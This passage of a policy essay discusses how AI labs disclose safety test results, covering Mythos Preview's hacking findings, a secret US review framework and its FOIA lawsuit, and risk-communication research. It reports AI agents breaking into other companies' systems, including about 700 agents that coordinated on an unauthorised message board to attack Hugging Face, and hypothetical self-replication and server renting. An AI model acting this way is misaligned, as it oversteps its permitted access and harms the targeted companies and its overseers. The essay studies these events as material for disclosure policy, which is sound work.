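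Anthropic gave more detail about software flaws that had been fixed. It described some of these, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, so it could commit to a claim without helping attackers. The code doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't changed.

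The week of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" but agreed that the danger was real. Schneier added that Aisle, a security company, had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. One reader believed that Aisle had told those models where to look, and that they often reported flaws in code that had none.

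In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie praised Anthropic's decision to hold the model back but described the published evidence as "a highlight reel". They complained specifically that Anthropic had not reported how often the model raised a false alarm. It had reported only that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 198. A software team can act on nearly all of a model's 1,000 reports if 900 are correct. If 900 of 10,000 are correct, both the team and an attacker would need experts to sort through them.

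Schneier and Lie wanted companies to publish overall performance figures and let independent auditors check them. This is reasonable, because a false-alarm rate would help the public judge the claim and be of little use to an attacker.

Outsiders supplied some of the missing evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

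Epoch AI distinguished between finding software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks, two abilities that much of the public argument had conflated. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, but it was less clear that it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, a software library that people had already searched with several AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. These results partly supported both the sceptics who said that older models could find many of the same flaws and Anthropic's researchers, who said that the ability to build complete attacks had worried them most.

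Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is good evidence that the restricted release was useful, though some of the flaws may have been found more because of the spending than because of the model.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's next major disclosure was of a weakness that hardly anyone could exploit. On 28 July 2026, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was in the third round of a competition to become an American standard.

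The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, measured in bits. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking a 64-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its appearance on a public mailing list, and the designers of HAWK withdrew it after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Qtonic, a security company, warned that people could misread the second figure, which measures the time from the public post to the public withdrawal, not how long anybody spent evaluating the attack.

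Publishing the attack was an easy decision because nobody yet relied on HAWK. Entrust, another security company, took the attack as a sign that the competition was working in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026). Entrust is right that such competitions exist to expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them. Even so, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the work as an incident or hazard. The entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), acknowledged that no system in use had been compromised. Anyone who measures the harm AI is doing by counting the monitor's entries will include this one.

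On the same day, Anthropic announced a second result, which was even easier to misunderstand. It was an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which protects data by scrambling it in repeated rounds. The attack works only on versions with fewer rounds than the full cipher, but a reader who saw only "AI", "weakness" and "AES" could easily worry about online banking. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) cautioned that the two results were "very different in quality".

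### Flaws have owners, but abilities often don't

Deadlines for disclosing software flaws work because someone can fix the flaw before the deadline, but a model's general abilities are harder to fix. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was good at hacking because it was good at coding and reasoning, so a developer could hardly remove its hacking skill without damaging the others. Anthropic can block dangerous requests to its own models, but it expected other developers' models to have similar abilities soon. The restricted release gave software makers time to repair particular flaws but did nothing to stop the next model from finding more.

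An ability is also harder to describe than a flaw, because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A Michigan bill would require large AI developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". As Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out, a legislator will picture someone taking down a power grid. A security researcher who uses a model to check a system for flaws may wonder whether the phrase covers that work.

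AI labs are also under less pressure to act. Project Zero can publish a flaw in Apple's software whether or not Apple is ready, but a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both the finder and the maker. Nobody can set the lab a deadline unless an outside tester has also found the ability and is free to publish the finding.

Some problems with AI models resemble software flaws. Suppose an outsider finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards on Alder's model. Alder can repair its own safeguards, and the outsider can publish after 45 or 90 days. If Alder instead finds that its model can copy itself to poorly protected servers, it can restrict the model, but other labs may soon have one that can do the same. The owners of all those servers need to prepare, and Alder has no way to tell them privately.

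## Deciding whether to withhold the list or the results

A lab that fears being misread could leave a test category off its list, or name the category and withhold the result. Whether either works depends on how readers interpret the omission, and in theory they should assume the worst.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. They showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, the seller reveals the quality even when it is poor, because buyers who hear nothing assume the worst possible quality.

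### How silence unravels

Suppose five labs each have one model, and an accurate test has graded the models for safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one model at each grade. Each lab knows its own grade. Customers know there is one model at each grade but not which lab has which, so they assume that any lab withholding its grade has the average grade of all the labs withholding theirs.

| Labs still silent | Grade customers assume | Labs that gain by publishing |
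|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

The two best labs publish first because customers are underrating them. Once they do, the average grade of the labs still silent falls, which gives the middle lab a reason to publish, and then the lab with grade 2. Only the worst lab stays silent, so customers can tell that it is the worst.

This depends on strong assumptions, such as that publishing does a lab no harm. If it does harm equivalent to losing three-quarters of a grade, because rivals learn from the results or plaintiffs quote them, the top three labs still publish. But the lab with grade 2 would be left with 1.25, less than the 1.5 it gets by keeping quiet, so neither it nor the worst lab publishes.

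Customers also have to know that the lab has a result to hide. If Alder, the invented lab, announces that it tested for self-replication and then gives no result, they know that one exists, but they can't tell an Alder that never mentions self-replication apart from a lab that didn't run the test. A lab with a bad result so has a reason to hide the test too, which is one argument for the legal duties to publish that some labs now have.

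Something like unravelling may have happened among the labs in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other companies' systems three times (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In August Meta became the third lab to disclose such a break-in (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). But the labs may have found their incidents at about the same time because they had all started checking, which would explain at least part of the sequence. Irregular, an outside company that had set up Meta's test incorrectly, described the error as the same kind that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

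### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the theory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a receiver who heard nothing should have guessed 1.

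Senders showed the high numbers and withheld many of the low ones. When a sender said nothing, receivers tended to guess too high. They knew that the sender had a number and wanted a high guess, but many still didn't fully infer that silence meant a low number. Senders predicted the guesses accurately on average, so those who hid a low number were usually right to expect that hiding it would benefit them.

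Silence can benefit a sender even when receivers are only a little trusting. If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by hiding it. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high.

Jin, Luca and Martin found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get hardly any feedback on their guesses about withheld results, because those results usually stay withheld. Investors, regulators and rival labs see more of what companies hide and are probably better at suspecting it. Silence is therefore likely to work better on the general public than on the people whose opinion can cost a lab money.

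Alder's test for self-replication catches 60 per cent of real abilities and has a 5 per cent rate of false alarms. Among 1,000 labs like Alder, of which 100 have a model with the ability, 105 will get a positive result and 895 a clean one. If 90 per cent of labs with a clean result publish it, but only 20 per cent of labs with a positive result do, about 174 labs will name the test without giving a result, and 52 of them will have a model that can copy itself. A sceptical reader will work out this risk when a result is missing, while a trusting reader will ignore the omission.

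| What Alder publishes | Trusting reader's estimate | Sceptical reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Test named, clean result | 4% | 4% |
| Test named, no result | 10% | 30% |
| Test named, positive result | 57% | 57% |

Alder should publish a clean result, since silence can only make it look worse. If the result is positive, Alder looks better saying nothing, even to sceptics, because they allow for the fact that some labs leave out clean results too. Readers' suspicion alone therefore isn't enough to make a lab disclose bad news. The sceptical reader's estimate of 30 per cent also depends on a guess about other labs' habits. If labs withheld clean and positive results equally often, perhaps because their lawyers objected to publishing any figures, readers would learn nothing from a missing result and both estimates would stay at 10 per cent.

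### A framework for testing that the public can't read

The US government has withheld much more than a result. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the secret benchmark for hacking ability. It also told federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. The framework was to set the terms of the government's 30 days with a model, including confidentiality and security, and to cover which "trusted partners" get early access. The order does not make the framework secret.

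On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline but would not say what was in it. The official conceded that it was unclassified but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials reviewed it with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies are working largely from memory, Axios reported in a September *Scoop* (2026).

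The public knows about the framework mostly through people who were briefed on it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either the capabilities or the risks. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework excludes models that anyone can download. During a review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

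Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document is still evolving. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since a foreign government or a developer could use it to plan around the review. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The second defence is weak, because Anthropic's policy keeps changing too, and the company publishes every version with a log of the changes.

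Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme harder to run. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials didn't brief may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework. Meanwhile, officials had told AI companies that they would hold a public event to promote it.

### What people supposed was in it

Some people thought the framework would favour the biggest companies. Smaller labs and makers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. Stan (2026) made the same charge in the headline *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. There is some evidence for it, because the largest labs commented on a draft while many small ones never saw the document. But Forlini reports that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. Leaving open models out of the review also spares their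 makers a burden, though outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought a "de facto licensing regime" was forming. According to the order, the framework is not a licence, but recent events gave his fear some basis. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes in June to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models. The department used an export power that, according to the complaint, no one had applied to an AI model before. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

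Others suspected favouritism or worse. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the abuse of executive power, argues that while the rules are secret, the public can't tell whether officials give some companies or countries special access because of undue influence. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has a record of playing companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies before. These are reasons to want the document, but they aren't evidence of what it contains. Press coverage lost that distinction. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* (2026) ran under a headline about allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption, and quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, as saying that Trump was "too busy cashing in" to protect the country.

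The possibility that the framework is thin, which would be embarrassing but innocent, got less attention. It is seven pages long, and people who have seen it say its main terms are vague. A government might well prefer not to show such a document to Congress, foreign allies, or companies it wants to impress. This would explain the secrecy about as well as favouritism does, so the secrecy is weak evidence for either.

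Publishing the document would settle much of the argument, and people who agree on little else have asked for it. In August a group of senators wrote to request a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the other signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, the consumer group that later sued the labs (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but warned that secrecy about the rest would reduce public trust in the government and entrench the largest labs. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI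 framework* that the break-in at Hugging Face and the release of Astra had added to the pressure.

### The lawsuit and the 30 records

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets Americans request government records. It also asked for the participants' names, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. It did not ask for the secret benchmark. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September, arguing that labs were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the usual timetable would come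 too late to be useful.

The government's first response came quickly, but nearly all of the 132 pages it handed over by mid-September were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn from them only that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Marcus wondered whether the blank pages were the policy, and remarked that conspiracy theorists might start to ask what the government was hiding. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for avoidable mistakes.

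In a filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

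The office did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that two of the records are the framework itself, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of the executive order. The other 28 are messages to AI labs that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The office said it withheld these because the names came from confidential customer lists. If so, the candidates came from the labs' own customers, which makes political favouritism somewhat less likely, although officials could still have chosen among them unfairly. The list has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms.

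The office relied partly on a national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified all or part of it since. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the records it reviewed in early November, and there appears to have been none since.

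The secrecy has not stopped people from misreading the government. People who might have argued about what the seven pages meant have instead argued about why they can't see them, and each refusal has led to another news story that encourages the more suspicious interpretations. Publishing the pages might have caused other problems, but the government could have done so and still kept the benchmark secret.

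### What outsiders find when labs publish

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a much more open response. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had happened, why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own analysis the same day. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Independent testers could study this failure in detail within about six weeks, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for it. Protect Democracy used this contrast in its lawsuit.

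Ordinary test results are useful to outsiders too, often because they reveal weaknesses that a lab didn't point out. A 2025 review of the biology and hacking tests reported by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims of safety. Typically, a company reported a high score and declared that the model was not too dangerous, without explaining how the score supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for instance, judged that its research tool Deep Research was not dangerous at hacking because it did not do well enough on professional-level challenges. The tool had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it.

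The published figures also showed how much a score depends on the tester's effort. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic warned that the two figures were not directly comparable, but the gap was far larger than the 0.03 improvement Anthropic's own tests found in the next version. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of this kind, allowing the model a single attempt. It then recalculated the score with several attempts, which is closer to how people use a model, and got about 0.72. Readers could not have spotted either problem if they had known only that both labs "test for AI research ability".

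Outside reviewers sometimes need more than the public version of a report to check its claims. In a November 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The claim was in the public report, but METR was able to check it because it had seen the unredacted version.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Even an accurate result can mislead if readers don't know whether the lab tested the model with its safeguards on. A model may give no useful answers to questions about nerve agents because it knows nothing about them, or because its developer trained it to refuse. In the second case, somebody who gets around the training or steals the model also gets the knowledge.

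In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that labs should publish results from both before and after mitigation, and they tried the idea on four models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused to answer. To measure willingness to answer, they turned questions from this set into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe.

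| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader with only the first column of results couldn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and a reader with only the second would treat o1 and Gemini alike. Suppose a score of 60 per cent is too dangerous. GPT-4o then needs better safeguards before any release. OpenAI could offer o1 through its own servers but would have to guard the model's files closely, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Claude and Gemini might be safe even to release for download. If scores up to 80 per cent are acceptable, all four models pass, but GPT-4o's compliance is still a warning about its successors.

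The numbers are only an illustration, because 10 to 15 per cent of 39 requests is just four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice scores as a stand-in. They consider the objection that a lab needs only one good argument for safety, so it needn't test whether a model refuses if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. They answer that the next model may have that knowledge, and the lab should find out beforehand whether its safeguards work. Another objection is that a lab may have to build a version without safeguards for the test, and somebody could steal it. They think strict security can deal with that risk, which is probably true of the best-protected labs and more doubtful for the rest.

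Bowen and colleagues surveyed published reports and found that few labs gave both results. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how low, and Google wrote, without giving a rate, that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models.

### Tests with a name and no result

Some labs have named a test and disclosed little else about it. Meta published only one sentence about its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons of mass destruction, saying it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on, which is crucial because anyone could download the model and remove them. Meta disclosed even less about Llama 4. It said it had tested whether the models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but did not share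 the results.

A lab can also omit only part of a result. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 showed "generally higher performance" than its predecessor on three simulated networks used as key indicators of catastrophic risk from hacking, but it gave no figure. The earlier model had already got through two of the three.

By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, readers should take these gaps as bad news, but they shouldn't assume the worst. Meta may have considered its results too dull to publish or its tests too crude to defend, and it also had its lawyers' concerns to consider. Llama 4's results were probably not alarming, because it was not the most capable model of its time. But outsiders can't be sure, and mentioning a test gives readers the impression that somebody has dealt with the risk.

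Comparisons between labs also mislead readers when some labs publish less than others. The 2025 review had pages of criticism for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but only a brief note about Meta, which had published less to criticise. A reader who counted the complaints would have ranked Meta as the most careful of the four.

### Whether publishing is worth the misreadings

The benefits are hard to compare with the harm. If the phone experiments are a guide, the harm is a small amount of worry spread over many people, though a headline can produce more. The benefit goes first to a few dozen specialists who read the tables, and reaches everyone else only if their findings change what a lab or a government does.

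The reviewer who criticised the three labs in 2025 didn't expect test results to have much effect on their decisions about safeguards or releases, and doubted that governments would use the results either. If that is right, publishing results improves safety less than its advocates hope. This view has been harder to hold since 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and later delayed another model. But Anthropic made these decisions using its own private knowledge, so they show that results matter and are weaker evidence that publishing them matters.

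Still, a category's name is enough to alarm someone who assumes that a lab tests only for what it has seen, and hardly any of the checks described above were possible from a name alone. A lab that publishes the list but withholds the results therefore still causes most of the alarm but loses most of the benefit. Results can also be misread, as they were in the stories of the TaskRabbit worker and the blackmailed engineer. In both cases, though, the testers had published the details that corrected the story, so a reader who doubted it could find them.

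Withholding both the list and the results avoids alarm for a while. It works best for a danger that nobody else names and that readers have no reason to ask about. But if the danger later becomes public through a leak, a lawsuit or an incident, readers will ask how long the lab had known.

Some results are too dangerous to publish. For those, Bowen and colleagues recommend, much as the STREAM standard does, that a lab share the details in confidence with a government institute. They also recommend that the lab say whether the model crossed a threshold and that the institute write a public summary. This gives sceptical readers something better than the lab's word, provided they trust the institute. The US government has made that harder, because a lab that says "the government has reviewed this model" is now asking the public to rely on a review whose rules they can't read.

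## Wording the disclosure, trying it on readers and correcting misreadings

People misread the GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 results and the October post on small models mostly because a condition was left out, such as who had helped the model or what the testers had told it to do. A lab can't stop other people from leaving out such conditions, but it can word its results to make that harder.

### What to put beside each category

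A lab should state beside each risk category why it ran the test, whether it tested ability or tendency, how much help the model had, what the test found, and what a null result can rule out. A separate methods chapter isn't enough, because a journalist who copies one paragraph won't include it.

Alder, the invented lab, has tested its model for resource acquisition. Its first draft might read like this:

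> We tested the model for autonomous resource acquisition, a key catastrophic risk. It was able to rent cloud servers in some trials. In further testing, we found no evidence of resource-seeking behaviour. The model remains below our threshold.

All of it is true, but one reader could conclude that the model has been renting servers on its own, and another that it never would. A second draft describes the same tests:

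> We test every model for resource acquisition, which means obtaining money, computing power, accounts or human help. No incident led to this test. When we told the model to rent a server, it succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. We had given it a browser, an email account and a small budget, and our engineers repaired any tool that broke. In a separate test, the model sorted invoices with a company payment card within reach, and we did not mention servers. It rented none in 500 runs. The true rate in such jobs could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, or higher if the model recognised the test. If the model succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts when told to rent a server, we would block its access to payment systems.

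| Change | False inference it addresses |
|---|---|
| "We test every model" and "No incident led to this test" | Alder must have seen its model do this |
| "When we told the model to" comes before the result | The model is inclined to rent servers |
| The browser, the budget and the repaired tools | The model managed without help |
| "6 of 20" replaces "in some trials" | The model usually succeeds |
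| "6 in 1,000" replaces "no evidence" | The model would never do it unasked |
| What Alder would do at 10 of 20 | Anything below the threshold is safe |

Alder should write "No incident led to this test" only if that is true. If it added the test because an earlier model had spent money without permission, it should say so, and readers would be right to worry more. A sentence about Alder's commitment to openness would be a poor substitute, because that kind of explanation did not calm people in the food-label experiment.

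Better wording can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 12 to 54 per cent, so Alder can't be sure that the model would stay below 10 successes if the engineers repeated the test. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the range would narrow to about 24 to 37 per cent.

The second draft is also about three times as long, so some people will stop reading sooner. No published experiment appears to have compared paragraphs like these, so the advice rests mainly on judgement about past misreadings. The vaccine experiments give it some indirect support, because specific descriptions, even of drawbacks, did more for trust than vague reassurance.

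### A scale of evidence that looked like a scale of danger

Readers can misunderstand a carefully worded disclosure if the category name above it is misleading. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts foods, chemicals and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. On 26 October 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco and asbestos. According to StatsChat's *Bacon vs cigarettes* (2015), the Telegraph had run a headline two days earlier calling bacon, ham and sausages "as big a cancer threat as smoking".

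Group 1 means the evidence is convincing, however small the effect. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), a set of questions and answers from the day of the announcement, attributes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat. Tobacco causes about a million, roughly 30 times as many. Eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 per cent. In *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (2016), the risk communication consultant Sandman calculated that this would raise an American's lifetime risk from about 4.5 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

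Sandman thinks IARC had answered "How sure are you?" and the public took it as an answer to "How bad is it?" IARC had explained the difference four times, but only in two documents linked at the bottom of its press release. Most reporters worked from the release, so the explanation should have been there, whatever IARC's motive. Sandman believes that IARC wanted people to misunderstand, but this is hard to establish from the text alone, and the release did quote an official who called the risk to an individual small.

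Sandman praises the Associated Press for telling readers in its second paragraph that salami is not as bad as cigarettes. But even in that paragraph, the AP first called Group 1 a "danger category", the mistake it then corrected.

IARC and WHO have tried several remedies. Within four days of the announcement, WHO responded to queries and expressions of concern by clarifying that the review did not ask people to stop eating processed meat (MercoPress, *WHO clarification*, 2015). In 2019 IARC changed the title of its review series from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards". IARC (2019) defines a hazard as something capable of causing cancer and a risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure.

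The most useful remedy came in 2023, when IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" and published that finding together with a review by JECFA, a separate expert committee on food additives, of how much people could safely consume (*Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, 2023). An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed the safe limit, so reporters had a quantity to put next to the alarming word. An American health official had warned beforehand that IARC's review could confuse consumers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Decades-Long Struggle to Figure Out Whether Aspartame Is Bad for You*.

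The original misreading has lasted for years. Science Feedback's *Claim that the World Health Organization finds "bacon as harmful as cigarettes"* (2018) corrected an article from that July, and Cancer Research UK's *Bacon, ham, hot dogs, salami* (2024) was still explaining the groups nine years after the announcement. Neither source shows how many people believe the claim.

Experiments suggest that the difference between a hazard and a risk is hard to explain. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review of research, describes a study in which people read a text about mobile phones that presented its findings either as identifying a hazard or as assessing a risk. In both cases, most people thought the text was assessing the risk, possibly because the hazard version still used the word "risk" in several places.

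Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues, in *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, tried to correct a different misreading. IARC had issued a press release classifying the fields from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic, and readers also became more worried about masts and power lines. The researchers gave 629 people an excerpt from the original, the excerpt with an added explanation, or a rewritten text. Both new versions stressed that the possible risk came only from phones. All three groups became more worried about phones, masts and power lines, and the new versions did no better than the original at limiting the worry to phones.

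OpenAI's "Critical" level has a similar flaw, because the name sounds like an emergency. A lab that keeps such a name should put a quantity next to it, as the aspartame release did. For an AI model, that means stating what it managed to attack, how often and with what help.

The other items on a list also affect how a category sounds. Understanding Uncertainty pointed out that when IARC classified mobile phones, some newspapers listed exhaust fumes and the pesticide DDT as other members of the group. It noted that newspapers could have chosen coffee and talcum powder instead, which give the opposite impression. A system card that lists resource acquisition directly after nerve agents likewise puts it beside something alarming. Alder could put both under "Tests we ran" instead of "Catastrophic risks", and call resource acquisition "obtaining money or computers". The IARC case is good evidence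 that names mislead people, but it doesn't show that these names would work better.

### Explanations that don't calm people

When readers are worried, it is natural to explain more. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, randomly divided 1,717 Australians into six groups to test two explanations. One group read nothing, and another read only that the legal limits on phone radiation protect people's health. The other four read that statement and tips for reducing exposure, such as using a headset.

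Some of those who read the tips also read that the authorities offered the tips to give worried people something they could do. Others read why the tips work, and one group read both explanations. Everyone then rated the danger of phone calls from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Danger of calls | Danger without precautions | Danger with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.07 | 4.30 | 3.08 |
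| Limits only | 4.21 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| Limits and tips | 4.35 | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| Limits, tips and the motive | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.01 |
| Limits, tips and why they work | 4.50 | 5.05 | 3.03 |
| All of these | 4.49 | 5.03 | 3.08 |

The tips alone made no significant difference, so the alarm earlier studies found did not appear. Explaining the motive made no significant difference either, which is discouraging for a lab that hopes to calm readers by explaining why it runs a test. However, the researchers didn't check whether people found the explanation convincing.

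Explaining why the tips work convinced people that they do. But it also raised the perceived danger of calls without precautions from 4.55 to 5.05, about a third of a standard deviation, and did not make calls with precautions seem any safer. To explain why a headset helps, the researchers had to tell people that exposure falls steeply with distance and that their own phone exposes them to more radiation than the masts do. Many readers probably remembered the point about their own phone. The explanation was also the longest text, so the amount of information may have worried people.

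These readers were not necessarily mistaken. If a headset removes most of the exposure, it makes sense to rate calls with and without one further apart.

The university's announcement of the study, KIT's *Technology Communication* (2016), reported that worries increased when people learned why the tips work. It left out that the increase was significant only for calls without precautions.

A lab could get the same reaction by explaining how well its safeguards work. Suppose Alder writes that its filters block 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons. Some readers will conclude that the model is very dangerous without its filters, and they may be right. Alder should publish the figure because people need it to judge what would happen if somebody stole the model, but it shouldn't expect the figure to reassure them.

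A denial such as "Our model has not copied itself" also puts the model and the danger in one sentence, as denials about GM food do. A reader who had never connected the two may remember the connection and forget the "not". Where it can, a lab should describe what did happen. If Alder's model got stuck when a cloud company asked for identification, "the model stopped at the identity check in all 50 attempts" is more informative than a denial and gives readers a reason to believe that the model did not copy itself. Whether to use such a sentence is still a judgement, because it has to appear under a heading that names the danger.

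### Trying the text on readers

Since plausible fixes can fail, Alder should test its wording before publishing it. It can start by interviewing about 15 people from outside the field. The interviewer asks each person to read the paragraph, put it away and retell it as if to a friend, then asks why they think Alder ran the test. Journalists will probably leave out the same conditions that people leave out when retelling it. If one reader in five makes a particular mistake, 15 interviews have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

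In *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile*, Ellermann, McDowell and colleagues (2022) similarly used focus groups to decide what to add to a standard summary of risks from food and other products. The groups included 18 members of the public and 23 experts.

Interviews can show which mistakes people make, but 15 people are too few to show how common a mistake is or whether a new draft reduces it. Alder needs a randomised comparison for that, in which readers are randomly assigned a draft. *Comparison of two statistical indicators in communicating epidemiological results to the population* used this design to compare two ways of presenting health findings to people in a high-risk area of Italy.

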